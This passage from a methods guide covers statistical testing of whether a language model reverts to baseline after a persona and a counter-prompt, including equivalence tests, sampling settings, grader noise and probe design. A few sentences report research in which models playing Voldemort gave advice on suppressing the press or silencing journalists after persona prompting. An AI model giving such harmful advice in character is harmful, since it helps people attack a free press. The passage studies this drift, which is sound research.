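| 1,000 | 4% | 5% | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes | Back within the margin, no residue detected |
| 2,000 | 4% | 7% | 1.8 to 4.2 | Yes | Yes | A real residue, smaller than the margin |
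| 1,000 | 4% | 12% | 6.0 to 10.0 | Yes | No | A real residue, larger than the margin |
| 100 | 4% | 7% | −2.3 to 8.3 | No | No | Undetermined, more data needed |

A significant difference without equivalence doesn't always mean the residue exceeds the margin. If the tester had found 4 and 12 percent with 400 replies per arm, the interval would have run from 4.9 to 11.1 points, which indicates a residue but leaves open that it is just under 5 points. Only an interval wholly outside the margins shows that the reversion is incomplete by the tester's own standard.

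TOST also changes the effect of collecting more data, which now helps a model pass only if it has recovered. A model with a true residue of 8 points will pass at most 5 percent of the time, however few replies the tester collects. A model that is back at 4 percent will pass a little over 60 percent of the time with 200 replies per arm and about 95 percent of the time with 400. In a very small study, the interval is usually wider than the margins, so almost no model can pass.

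The simple formula for the standard error is unreliable when the behaviour is rare and the sample is small. If each arm has 20 replies and none contains a persona claim, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the model passes on almost no evidence. Yet a model that makes persona claims in nearly 14 percent of its replies would produce none in a sample of 20 about one time in twenty. For counts this low, the tester needs an interval designed for small samples.

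### Detectable differences inside the margin

Four models tested on the puzzle benchmark *NOLLI* are real examples of this result. They passed an equivalence test despite a detectable difference between their English and Korean performance. McNemar's test detected the differences on 900 items that exist in both languages. The test ignores items a model got right in both languages or wrong in both, and checks whether the remaining items favour one language.

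DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher in English than in Korean by 4.8 points, Qwen3.5-27B by 3.3 and Gemini 3.1 by 2.4, while EXAONE-4.0 scored 3.2 points higher in Korean. *NOLLI* describes such results as "statistically distinguishable, practically equivalent".

The second half of that phrase has better support than the first. The researchers adjusted the equivalence tests for testing twelve models, but not McNemar's tests. The four p-values were 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. With twelve tests, the same adjustment would require the smallest to be below about 0.004, so none of the four differences would remain significant.

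The equivalence results hold after the adjustment but depend on the choice of margin. The published p-values imply a 90 percent interval of roughly 2 to 8 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which fits within the benchmark's 10-point margin but not within a 5-point one. *NOLLI* warns that passing the equivalence test doesn't imply equal accuracy in the two languages.

### Testing only one side

A tester who worries only about leftover traces of the captain might run just the upper test, with the null hypothesis δ ≥ +m. Drug researchers call this a non-inferiority test and use it to show that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin. It is suitable when a difference in the other direction would do no harm.

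Lakens gives an example from psychology, where an earlier study had found that people made harsher moral judgements after exposure to organic food. A replication found average judgements of 5.22 with organic food and 5.25 without it, on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two one-sided tests gave p-values of 0.001 and 0.004, so the averages were equivalent within that margin. Lakens notes that the upper test alone would have been enough, because the original claim concerned only harsher judgements.

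A non-inferiority test can't show a return to baseline, which requires the difference to be small in both directions, because the test sets no limit on overshoot. After Shnaidman's reset, Llama-3.1-8B overshot on the misconception questions, with a 95 percent interval from −8.0 to −3.6 points. It would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin, but it would fail TOST with a margin of 5 points because even the narrower 90 percent interval extends below −5.

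A tester who checked only whether scores were still too low would also wrongly record a full recovery for the Claude models that overshot their baseline in Ding and colleagues' experiment.

Running both tests doesn't help if the measure can't fall by as much as the margin. In the worked example, the model makes persona claims in 4 percent of baseline replies, so the recovered share can't be more than 4 points lower. With a margin of 5 points, the hypothesis δ ≤ −m is false before the tester collects any data, and TOST reduces to a non-inferiority test.

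To detect overshoot, the tester has to measure something the model does often at baseline. Suppose the model mentions the sea in 60 percent of its baseline replies to questions about boats. If it mentions the sea in only 45 percent after the counter-prompt, it is probably avoiding the subject, and it would fail a two-sided test with enough replies.

### Equivalence tests that assume equivalence

Some papers call a procedure an "equivalence test" even though it starts by assuming the equivalence it is supposed to check. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) studied circuits, small parts of a model's network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. A circuit that does the whole job should perform as well as the full model, so they ran both on the same inputs and counted how often the circuit did better.

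Their null hypothesis is that the circuit's chance of doing better is within a tolerance ε of one half:

|P(circuit does better) − ½| < ε

They set ε to 0.1. The circuit passes unless the test rejects this hypothesis, which would mean that the circuit and the model are not equivalent. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who doubts the match, whereas in TOST it is on whoever claims it.

Such a test has the same weakness as an ordinary significance test. By Shi and colleagues' formula, a circuit that did better than the full model on only 2 of 10 inputs would pass, with a p-value of 0.18. A circuit that did better on 20 of 100 inputs would fail decisively, although the proportion is the same. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they hope to retain the null hypothesis in this test and that they did not study how often the test misses a real difference.

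The weakness seems to have done little harm in their study, because all four circuits from trained models failed. These circuits did better than the full model on 3 to 24 percent of inputs.

Rejecting this kind of null hypothesis shows that a difference exceeds the tolerance, which a significant result in an ordinary test doesn't show. A tester could use the same design to show that a counter-prompt had failed, but showing that it had worked requires a null hypothesis under which it failed.

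### The Bayesian alternative

TOST limits how often a tester who uses it repeatedly will wrongly declare equivalence. It doesn't give the probability that a particular model is back at its baseline, so a 90 percent interval inside the margins doesn't mean that the model has a 90 percent chance of being back. Bayesian analysis gives a probability for the particular case.

The tester starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each size of residue is before the experiment, and combines it with the data to get the posterior distribution. The tester then adds up the posterior probability between −m and +m, a range Bayesians call the region of practical equivalence. If the total is high enough, say above 95 percent, the tester accepts that the model has returned to its baseline.

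The drawback is that the result depends on the prior. The next table gives the probability that the true residue is within 5 percentage points of zero in the worked example, where persona claims appear in 4 percent of baseline replies and 7 percent of recovered ones. The calculation uses a normal approximation.

| Prior belief about the residue | Before any data | 100 replies per arm | 2,000 replies per arm |
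|---|---|---|---|
| No preference for any size | – | 73% | Over 99% |
| Optimistic: centred on 0 points, standard deviation 2 | 99% | 99% | Over 99% |
| Pessimistic: centred on 10 points, standard deviation 5 | 16% | 49% | Over 99% |

When the prior favours no particular size of difference, the Bayesian result is close to the TOST result. The 27 percent probability that the difference lies outside the region is the sum of the two one-sided p-values, 0.267 and 0.006.

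The optimist, by contrast, would declare a return to baseline from 100 replies per arm, a sample that leaves TOST undecided. The optimist was already 99 percent sure before the experiment and the data hardly changed that, so a small study has again produced a pass, this time because of the tester's assumptions. The same data raise the pessimist's probability from 16 to 49 percent, a larger change but not enough for a pass. With 2,000 replies per arm, all three testers would accept that the residue is within the margin.

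Prior beliefs about counter-prompts can reasonably differ this much, since the retained fractions in existing experiments range from nearly nothing to about 80 percent. A tester who prefers the Bayesian method should therefore fix the prior before collecting replies and show whether a pessimistic prior would change the conclusion. Lakens thinks the two approaches address complementary questions and suggests that researchers can report both.

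## How do temperature, random seeds and repeated runs affect the test?

Temperature changes the distribution of replies that the test compares, and the seed affects only which replies are sampled from it. Repeating the probe set reduces sampling noise, but it can't make up for having too few questions. A tester who asks ten questions a hundred times each gets a thousand replies but learns only how the model answers those ten questions.

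### Temperature

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Temperature, T, controls how the software turns these scores into probabilities. If token i has the logit ℓᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature makes the likeliest tokens even likelier, and a high one evens out the differences. Suppose a model is about to begin its reply with "Yes" or "Aye", with probabilities of 60 and 40 percent at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 69 and 31 percent, and at T = 2 they become 55 and 45. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so at that setting the software simply picks the token with the highest score.

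Testing at temperature 0 seems to remove the noise, but it also removes nearly all of the distribution, so it can hide a large change. Suppose the probability of "Aye" is 2 percent at baseline and 40 percent after the counter-prompt. At temperature 0 the model outputs "Yes" in both arms and the test shows a perfect match, while users at temperature 1 get "Aye" 40 percent of the time. Temperature 0 can also exaggerate a small change, since a rise in the probability of "Aye" from 49 to 51 percent would turn every "Yes" into "Aye".

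A test at temperature 0 therefore supports conclusions about a product that runs at temperature 0. For any other product, the tester should use that product's settings in all three arms, including any rule that excludes unlikely tokens.

### What a seed fixes

Computers generate random numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe how most current software for running language models uses them. It draws a random number zᵢ for each token and picks the token with the largest value of

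ℓᵢ + T × zᵢ

The numbers zᵢ come from the Gumbel distribution because picking the largest total then reproduces exactly the probabilities in the temperature formula. The seed fixes the zᵢ but not the logits, which depend on the prompt and on how the computer carries out the arithmetic.

A tester who sends the same prompt ten times with the same seed gets nearly the same reply each time. Treating these as ten independent replies makes the standard error far too small, so each repetition needs its own seed.

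Using the same seed in the baseline and recovered arms makes little difference for long replies. The two arms have different prompts, so their logits differ, and after the first token where the replies differ, the same random numbers apply to different texts.

Even the same prompt and seed don't guarantee the same reply. Karvonen and colleagues developed DiFR to check whether a company runs the model it advertises. A verifier replays the company's output with the same seed and compares the tokens, and over 98 percent of them match. If each token had a 98 percent chance of matching, independently of the others, only about 13 percent of 100-token replies would be identical.

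### Why served models vary at temperature 0

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two tokens have almost the same logit, a difference this small can decide which one has the higher logit, and the rest of the reply then depends on that token.

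The order changes because a server processes many users' requests in batches. Thinking Machines Lab, in a post quoted by Willison (2025), attributes the inconsistent results of nearly all model services mainly to varying load, which changes the batch size. In one test cited by Karvonen and colleagues, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights produced 80 different outputs from 1,000 runs of the same input at temperature 0.

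LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a remedy that replaces the routines for adding up long lists of numbers with versions that add them in the same order at any batch size. A tester who runs an open model can use such software, but one who sends requests to a company's servers usually can't control whether the servers use it.

A model's average score can vary between runs even when the temperature is 0. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave models puzzles that require sorting a list by swapping neighbouring items, and ran the same set three times at temperature 0. Llama-3.1-8B solved 16.8, 18.6 and 19.8 percent of the harder puzzles. For the four open models with separately published runs, the best and worst runs differed by 2.8 to 3.6 points.

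That is more variation than independent randomness on each puzzle would produce. Guo and colleagues calculate that the runs varied as if each contained about 600 independent puzzles instead of 5,000, and they infer that batching and similar choices affect whole groups of puzzles together. In the published figures, the first run scored lowest and the third highest for all four models, a pattern they don't discuss. If the runs were independent, their scores would fall in the same order for all four models only once in 216 times, so something may have changed between the runs.

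If a tester collects the baseline arm on Monday and the recovered arm on Tuesday, anything that changed overnight will look like an effect of the captain or cancel a real one. Mixing the requests from all arms in random order spreads such changes evenly across them.

The arms should also run on the same software. Karvonen and colleagues found that switching one of their three models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to another standard inference program caused deviations about as large as storing part of the model's working memory at lower precision did. They conclude that users have to decide for themselves whether such differences count as noise.

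### Reading the probabilities directly

Shnaidman's method of reading answer probabilities from the model works for any question with a short list of possible answers. For example, if a model rating a statement from 1 to 5 has a 50 percent probability of answering 2, 30 percent of answering 3 and 20 percent of answering 4, its expected score is 2.7. A single run at temperature 0 would record a 2. A hundred sampled runs would average about 2.7, with some error, but the expected score can be calculated directly from the probabilities without repeated runs.

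The method can't measure how often a model's longer replies contain a persona claim. Software can calculate the probability of one reply, but the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every possible reply that contains such a claim, and there are far too many. A model may also behave differently when it must answer with one letter than when it can explain its answer. And the tester needs access to the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

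### More replies or more prompts?

For free-form replies, the tester has to sample, and the results are then noisy because replies to the same prompt differ and because the counter-prompt's effect varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a model might drop the captain persona completely when it talks about packing a suitcase but return to it when it talks about boats.

Suppose the tester uses n prompts and collects k replies to each of them in each arm. The variance of the observed residual difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

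(variance of the true difference across prompts) / n + 2 × (within-prompt variance) / (nk)

The factor of 2 appears because both arms contain sampling noise. If one arm is noisier, the sum of the two arms' within-prompt variances replaces the doubled variance.

For example, if a behaviour appears in a fifth of the replies to a typical prompt, its within-prompt variance is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. If the true residual difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across prompts, its variance is 0.01.

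| Prompts (n) | Replies per prompt in each arm (k) | Replies per arm | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.057 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.036 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.102 |

With 100 prompts, increasing the replies per prompt from one to ten cuts the standard error from 5.7 points to 2.0. More replies can't bring it below 1.0, because the first term doesn't depend on k. Reading probabilities directly has the same limit, since it is equivalent to sampling an unlimited number of replies.

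The four rows with 1,000 replies per arm show why replies to one prompt aren't independent evidence about new prompts. A tester who asks a thousand times what to pack for a weekend away gets a very precise estimate for that question but learns almost nothing about how the model answers questions about boats. A formula that treats the thousand replies as independent would give a standard error of about 0.02 in each of these rows, which is about a fifth of the correct value in the last row.

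The first term disappears if the tester is drawing conclusions only about the prompts in the probe set. This makes sense for a product that asks every customer the same ten questions, but most assistants have to answer questions nobody has written down in advance.

In practice there is no need to estimate the two variances separately. The tester averages the k replies to each prompt in each arm and subtracts one average from the other, which leaves one difference per prompt. The standard deviation of these n differences, divided by √n, is the standard error, and it includes both sources of noise. (Paraphrases of one question don't count as separate prompts here.)

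### How much do models vary in practice?

*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) introduces PERSIST, a framework for measuring how stable a model's answers are, and shows how much they can vary between prompts. The researchers asked 25 open models to rate statements such as "Is talkative" from 1 to 5, and repeated the questionnaire in 250 random orders. Even in models with more than 400 billion weights, ratings of the same statement had a standard deviation above 0.3 points.

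Most of these experiments ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the spread. The models answered the statements one after another in a single conversation, so reordering them changed what came before each one. For a test of recovery, asking each probe question in its own copy of the conversation is therefore safer, because the answer to question 12 then doesn't depend on questions 1 to 11.

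Temperature 0 may also exaggerate the instability. When a 3 and a 4 are almost equally likely, a tiny shift in probability changes the recorded answer by a whole point. Tosato and colleagues found more variation where the model was less certain of its answer (a correlation of 0.47), but uncertainty explained only part of the variation.

Keeping the previous questions and answers in the conversation made ratings much more variable in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion weights, but less variable in the four larger ones. The recovered arm always has a longer history than a bare baseline, so the two arms may not be equally noisy.

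*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured the variation between separate conversations at each provider's default settings. Seven models filled in a questionnaire about ADHD symptoms, scored from 0 to 36, up to 50 times in each condition. Depending on the condition, the models were given a persona with low, moderate or high symptoms, or no persona.

Without a persona, the scores had a standard deviation of 4.45 points across all models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone it was 0.88, and for DeepSeek V3.2 it was 6.28. In an equivalence test with 50 runs in each arm and the same spread in both, the 90 percent interval would extend about 0.3 points either side of the observed difference for Claude and 2.1 points for DeepSeek. With a margin of 2 points, DeepSeek could not pass even if its average scores in the two arms were identical.

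Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues describe the models' self-reports as highly stable, partly because differences between repeated conversations made up only about 7 percent of the total variance. But that total includes the differences between the personas, whose average scores ranged from 1.2 to 29, and almost any noise is small compared with that range. A tester who wants to know whether a model is within 2 points of its baseline has to compare the noise with those 2 points.

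### Noise from a grader

When another model scores the replies, its inconsistencies add to the within-prompt variance. Suppose the grader gives each reply a score between 0 and 1, and its random errors have a variance of 0.04. In the example with 100 prompts and ten replies to each, the within-prompt variance rises from 0.16 to 0.20 and the standard error from 0.020 to 0.022. This increase in the standard error is small, and collecting more replies makes it smaller.

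Grading errors on yes-or-no questions do more harm. Suppose a grader catches 80 percent of persona claims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the replies that contain none. If the true rates are 4 percent at baseline and 12 percent after the counter-prompt, the measured rates will be about 8 and 14 percent, so a difference of 8 points shrinks to 6. A true difference of 6 points would shrink to 4.5, and with enough replies the model would wrongly pass a test with a 5-point margin. More data can't correct this, but a hand-scored sample of replies can show how much the grader shrinks the difference.

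Graders may also become less reliable later in a conversation. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had three models rate how strongly each persona came across, and calculated the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance in a single rating that reflects real differences between conversations. It was 0.90 for single texts, but in longer conversations it fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. It may have fallen partly because the stronger personas faded over the same turns, which left less real difference to detect. Averaging the three models' ratings raises the turn-18 figure to about 0.87. The recovered arm comes from late in a conversation, so a grader that the tester has checked only on short baseline replies may do worse on it.

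### How many prompts does the test need?

The required number of prompts depends on the variance of the per-prompt differences, σ², and on the equivalence margin, m. If the model has truly returned to its baseline, two one-sided tests will confirm this 80 percent of the time with about

n = 8.6 × σ² / m²

The constant is (1.645 + 1.282)². The first number is the cut-off for each one-sided test at the 5 percent level. The second leaves a 10 percent chance of failing each test, so the chance of failing one of them is 20 percent. With a standard deviation of 0.30 and a margin of 0.05, the tester needs about 309 prompts.

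Collecting more replies to each prompt lowers σ². The next table uses the same two variances as before, 0.01 and 0.16, and a margin of 5 points.

| Replies per prompt in each arm | Standard deviation of the differences | Prompts needed | Replies per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 1,131 | 1,131 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 309 | 1,236 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 144 | 1,440 |
| Probabilities read directly | 0.10 | 35 | None |

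Sampling one reply per prompt requires the fewest replies in total, but sampling four requires over 800 fewer prompts and only about 100 more replies. Four is the better choice if good prompts are hard to write.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a true difference of zero, and counter-prompts usually leave some difference from baseline. If the true difference is 2 points, the tester needs about 620 prompts instead of 309 for the same chance of a pass. The tester also needs a pilot run to estimate σ² before the main experiment.

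### When a behaviour never appears

If a rare behaviour doesn't occur in n independent replies, the upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. This is known as the rule of three. The limit comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where p is the rate at which n replies would contain no cases 5 percent of the time. For large n, the solution is close to 3/n.

If 300 replies contain no persona claims, the rate of such claims is at most about 1 percent. To lower that limit to 0.1 percent, the tester needs 3,000 replies with no claims. Because the baseline rate can't be negative, the recovered arm's rate can exceed it by no more than the same limit.

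The replies have to be independent, though. Suppose one prompt in fifty brings the captain back every time and the others never do. A tester who collects 30 replies to each of ten prompts has an 82 percent chance of missing the captain in all 300 replies. With one reply to each of 300 different prompts, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

### An equivalence test on three runs

An equivalence test in Guo and colleagues' puzzle experiment shows the problem with reducing thousands of replies to a few averages. They tested whether telling a model to reason for longer helps it solve the puzzles. For each model, they compared three average scores with the instruction to three without it, using a margin of 5 points.

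GPT-4o scored 0.8 points higher with the instruction (p = 0.38). If that p-value comes from the same paired comparison as the equivalence test, the 90 percent interval is roughly −1.3 to 2.9 points, well inside the margin. The interval accounts for having only three runs, which raises the cut-off from 1.645 to 2.92.

The arithmetic seems to hold up, but the three runs measure the wrong kind of variation. All of them used the same puzzles at temperature 0, and the seeds (42, 2024 and 2025) were only labels. The runs differ because of batching and rounding. At best, the interval shows how much the results would vary if somebody ran the same puzzles again on the same machines, and more runs would not have changed that.

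Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and call their equivalence result suggestive. They point out that comparing the two conditions puzzle by puzzle would have been a stronger test and required no further runs of the models. They couldn't do it because their records didn't link each puzzle's results across the two conditions. A tester can avoid this problem by saving every reply with its prompt ID, condition and repetition number.

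### Testing the baseline against itself

A baseline replicate is a second, independent set of baseline replies. The tester runs it through the same software, grader and equivalence test as the recovered arm. The true difference between two baselines is zero, so the replicate should pass.

If the test fails on the two baselines because the interval is too wide, the study is too small to show that anything has returned to its baseline, and the tester needs more data. If it fails because the baselines really differ, something in the process has changed, such as the server, the grader or the code that extracts the scores, and more data won't help.

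Such changes happen in real services. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The software kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. They also cite tests of companies that served the open model Kimi K2. On a rough measure of tool use, some companies' versions matched a reference version only 61 to 72 percent of the time. If a tester's requests went to a different version halfway through, the tester would see a residue unrelated to the captain.

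The replicate baseline should be run in the same period as the recovered arm, because two baselines from the same hour will agree even if the server changes the next day. One replicate can also mislead by chance, since a 90 percent interval will exclude zero in one of ten comparisons between identical baselines. Several replicates give a better estimate of the ordinary variation. If they differ from each other by up to 4 points, a recovered arm that is 4 points from the baseline is no evidence that the captain had a lasting effect.

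## Which prompts and control conversations make the comparison fair?

A comparison is fair if the arms differ only in the exposure and the counter-prompt. The tester should ask the same version of the model the same questions, word for word, in every arm, with the same decoding settings and during the same period. The baseline arm also needs a conversation before the questions, because a model may answer differently late in any long conversation, even if it has not been playing a character such as a captain.

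### What has to match

Asking different questions in each arm of a comparison can make it look as if the model has changed. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *Personascope*, a set of tests that measures how deeply a model adopts a persona. In one of their transcripts, a model playing the Harry Potter villain Voldemort refuses a request about dangerous chemicals at turn 3 and gives advice on suppressing the press at turn 9. They present this as a gradual erosion of the model's limits, but the model might have given the same advice at turn 3. To tell whether the conversation changed the model's behaviour, they would need to ask both questions at both turns.

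The exposure also has to be identical in the exposed and recovered arms, because different prompts for the same persona can have different effects. Berczi and colleagues scored, from 0 to 1, how far a persona pushed GPT-4.1 towards harmful answers. Four system prompts that told the model to stay in character as Voldemort scored between 0.56 and 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort" alone scored only 0.18, although the model took on the identity almost as fully.

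Even a polite introduction to a question can change the score. Before each question in their coding sessions, Ding and colleagues asked the model to set the coding task aside for a moment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.66 on their scale from 0 to 3 with this line and 0.92 without it. They point out that 0.92 is still well below the 1.47 the model scored after filler text, but they collected the filler score with the line in place, so the two figures aren't matched. In a test of reversion, a line like this is also a weak counter-prompt, which would make the exposed and recovered arms harder to tell apart.

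Some model names, such as mistral-large-latest, refer to whatever version the company currently serves. It is safer to use a fixed version name where the company offers one, and to save the date and time of every reply.

### Pairing by prompt

A model's behaviour usually varies far more from one question to another than it does because of a counter-prompt's remaining effect. Suppose the tester measures how often replies to four questions mention the sea, and collects enough replies to make sampling noise negligible.

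| Question | B | R | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should I pack for a weekend away? | 10% | 13% | 3 |
| Where could I go on holiday? | 40% | 44% | 4 |
| What kinds of boat are there? | 80% | 82% | 2 |
| How do I fill in a tax return? | 0% | 3% | 3 |
| Average | 32.5% | 35.5% | 3 |

The two arms have standard deviations of 35.9 and 35.6 points. If the tester treats them as unrelated samples, the standard error of the difference is √(35.9²/4 + 35.6²/4), or about 25 points. The four paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.8 points, so the paired standard error is 0.8/√4, or 0.4 points. The residual difference is 3 points either way, but treating the arms as unrelated makes it look too uncertain to interpret.

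The reason is that each question's own tendency to bring up the sea appears in both arms. Write dᵢ for that tendency, δᵢ for the residue on question i, and eᵢ and fᵢ for the sampling noise in the two arms:

Bᵢ = dᵢ + eᵢ

Rᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢ + fᵢ

Rᵢ − Bᵢ = δᵢ + fᵢ − eᵢ

The subtraction removes dᵢ but leaves the sampling noise, so pairing helps less when there are few replies per question. For example, a test might use 400 questions and a behaviour that appears in 30 percent of replies overall, with a standard deviation of 30 points in its rate between questions. If the residue is the same for every question, pairing lowers the standard error from 3.2 to 2.4 points with one reply per question in each arm, and from 2.3 to 0.8 points with ten.

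Pairing also separates questions the model could never answer from those it got wrong because of the exposure. After Shnaidman's reset, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 91 percent of the MMLU-Pro questions incorrectly, which looks catastrophic. But 70 percent of the questions had been wrong at baseline too, and 22 percent had gone from right to wrong. (That was still nearly four fifths of the questions it had originally answered correctly.)

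Conversations also differ from one another. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* includes an analysis that subtracts each conversation's first score from its later ones, so that a high or low starting score doesn't distort the comparison. In the captain example, the tester can start the exposed and recovered arms from copies of the same conversation.

### Which probes to include

A probe set for the captain needs questions of several kinds.

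| Kind of probe | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Persona should show | "What did you do yesterday?" | Confirm that the exposure worked and measure what remains |
| Shared topic, common at baseline | "What kinds of boat are there?" | Catch overshoot |
| No link to the persona | "How do I fill in a tax return?" | Catch a spill into unrelated answers |
| Negative control | "What is 7 times 8?" | Catch faults in the software, grader or model service |

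The obvious question, "Who are you?", may be one of the least useful. Ding and colleagues sorted their 25 questions into five groups and averaged the results for six models that had drifted. The coding session lowered scores by only 0.09 points on identity questions, but by 0.63 on questions such as "Are we friends?" A model's answer about its identity can also change when other behaviour does not. Berczi and colleagues used four methods to give GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, and every version gave his name. But when they asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had only seen examples in its context refused, while the one with a system prompt offered advice.

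*Personascope* avoids this problem by using a fixed panel of 30 items, so a tester can compare results item by item across personas, models and ways of inducing a persona. Most of the items concern the model's identity, its behaviour on questions about values, or what it claims to know. Another model sorts each reply into a category, and an item's score is the share of repeated runs in which the reply falls into the category of interest.

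The panel would still need changes before anyone could use it on the captain. Its overall measure of changed behaviour mostly tests for harmful or misaligned answers, and the model scored near zero on it even after deeply adopting Curie, a harmless persona. The captain would probably score near zero too, so the measure would show no shift whose reversal could be tested. One of the identity items also asks the model to step out of any character and say who it is. This request is a counter-prompt, so it can't serve as an ordinary probe in the exposed arm.

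Negative controls are easy to run and sometimes reveal a problem. Ding and colleagues asked 22 models five factual questions, such as the capital of France, and found no gap between the session and the filler for 21 of them. The exception was DeepSeek V3, whose provider had returned an empty reply. However, their grader checked for personal claims, which a short factual answer such as "56" is unlikely to contain. Scoring the same answers for correctness and length as well would make the control more demanding.

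### Paraphrases and held-out probes

Each probe should come in several wordings, because a model may react to a particular phrase rather than to the question's meaning. Ding and colleagues used ten. All the wordings must also be neutral. In *Personascope*, a model playing Voldemort rationalised its character's claims in 94 percent of replies to a leading question but 55 percent of replies to an open one. Another result fell from 80 percent to zero with open wording. Berczi and colleagues now use the open wordings for all their main scores.

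Multiple-choice probes also need their options in more than one order. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) presents every item with its options in forward and reverse order. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models 120 statements about personality with the five options in three different orders. Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer all three times for only 8 percent of the statements, compared with 4 percent expected from random choice. A tester who changed the order between arms could mistake the resulting change in answers for an effect of the captain.

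The tester should hold back some probes until the counter-prompt is final. Suppose the tester tries ten counter-prompts that all leave a true residue of 6 points, and measures each with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the lowest measured residue will be about 3 points on average, purely by chance. On new probes, the counter-prompt that produced it will show a residue of 6 points on average.

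A counter-prompt can do well by luck, but also because its wording anticipates the questions, as in Ding and colleagues' anchor. They also chose that anchor by comparing four candidates on the same two kinds of test that they used to measure its success. For the captain, the held-out probes should cover different topics as well as different wordings, because a counter-prompt tuned on questions about boats might have no effect on the answer to a question about the weather.

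### One copy of the conversation for each probe

If a tester asks all the probes in one conversation, the model reads its earlier answers before giving each new one, and they can strongly influence it. Sandhan and colleagues examined models that normally chose the middle option for two or three of 120 statements. When the researchers falsified the history so that each model appeared to have chosen the middle option every time, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for every statement.

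In a captain test, an early answer in a sailor's voice could therefore lead to more of them, while a plain answer could suppress them. Keeping earlier answers in the conversation can also make a model look more stable than it is. When GPT-3.5-Turbo's previous answers were kept, its agreement across the three option orders rose from 12 to 59 percent, perhaps because it was following the pattern of those answers.

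Those models are old, but question order also matters in newer studies. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026), one pair of yes-or-no questions always got two noes in one order but got two yeses in 39 percent of runs in the other. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) puts 36 survey questions to a model playing 1,141 people. When the researchers repeated the survey in the same order, up to 14 percent of the simulated people changed their answer to a given question. With a random order, up to 32 percent did.

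Randomising the order spreads this contamination over the probes but doesn't remove it. Forking the conversation does:

1. Save the conversation at the point where the test should begin.
2. Make a copy, add one probe, and record the reply.
3. Discard the copy, and go back to the saved conversation for the next probe.

Each probe then follows the conversation history with no other probes in between, and the tester can continue the original conversation and test it again later. But the model has to process the whole history for every probe. With 400 probes and a 10,000-token history, getting one reply to each probe in one arm means processing 4 million tokens of history.

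A less obvious weakness of forking is that all the probes share whatever was peculiar about that one conversation. Ding and colleagues had 1,140 measurements of reply length, but from only three sessions. Differences between the sessions made up only 2.9 percent of the variance, which they take as evidence that no single session drove the result. The sessions still contribute 0.048/3, or 0.016, to the variance of the overall average, while everything else contributes 1.634/1,140, or 0.0014. For a claim about new sessions, the choice of sessions therefore adds about eleven times as much variance as all the other noise. A tester would do better with 20 captain conversations and 20 probes after each than with 400 probes after one.

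### Three possible baselines

The recovered arm contains a long conversation, an exposure and a counter-prompt. The choice of baseline determines which of their effects appear in the residual difference.

| Baseline | What R minus this baseline contains |
|---|---|
| Empty context | Leftover exposure, the effect of a long conversation, and the counter-prompt's own effect |
| Neutral conversation of equal length | Leftover exposure and the counter-prompt's own effect |
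| Neutral conversation of equal length, then the counter-prompt | Leftover exposure |

An empty context is a suitable control when a user wants to know whether continuing the conversation is as good as starting a new one. *SPASM* (2026), which measures how simulated characters drift, uses a similar baseline, questioning each character before the conversation begins. With this kind of baseline, any ordinary effect of a long conversation counts as drift.

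The neutral conversation without a counter-prompt is the best control for the main test, because it shows how the model would have behaved at that point if nobody had assigned it the captain role. The comparison also needs the version with a counter-prompt, since an instruction to drop a role may change a model that never had one.

The exposed and recovered arms and the two neutral conversations form a 2 × 2 design. The invented figures below give the share of answers about boats that mention the sea.

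| | No counter-prompt | Counter-prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral conversation | 60% | 48% |
| Captain conversation | 92% | 50% |

The counter-prompt lowers the figure by 12 points even without a captain. The recovered arm is 10 points below the ordinary baseline, which is 2 points above the level with the counter-prompt alone. So the effect of the exposure has almost gone, and the model has overshot the baseline because the instruction makes it avoid the sea. A gentler counter-prompt might fix the overshoot.

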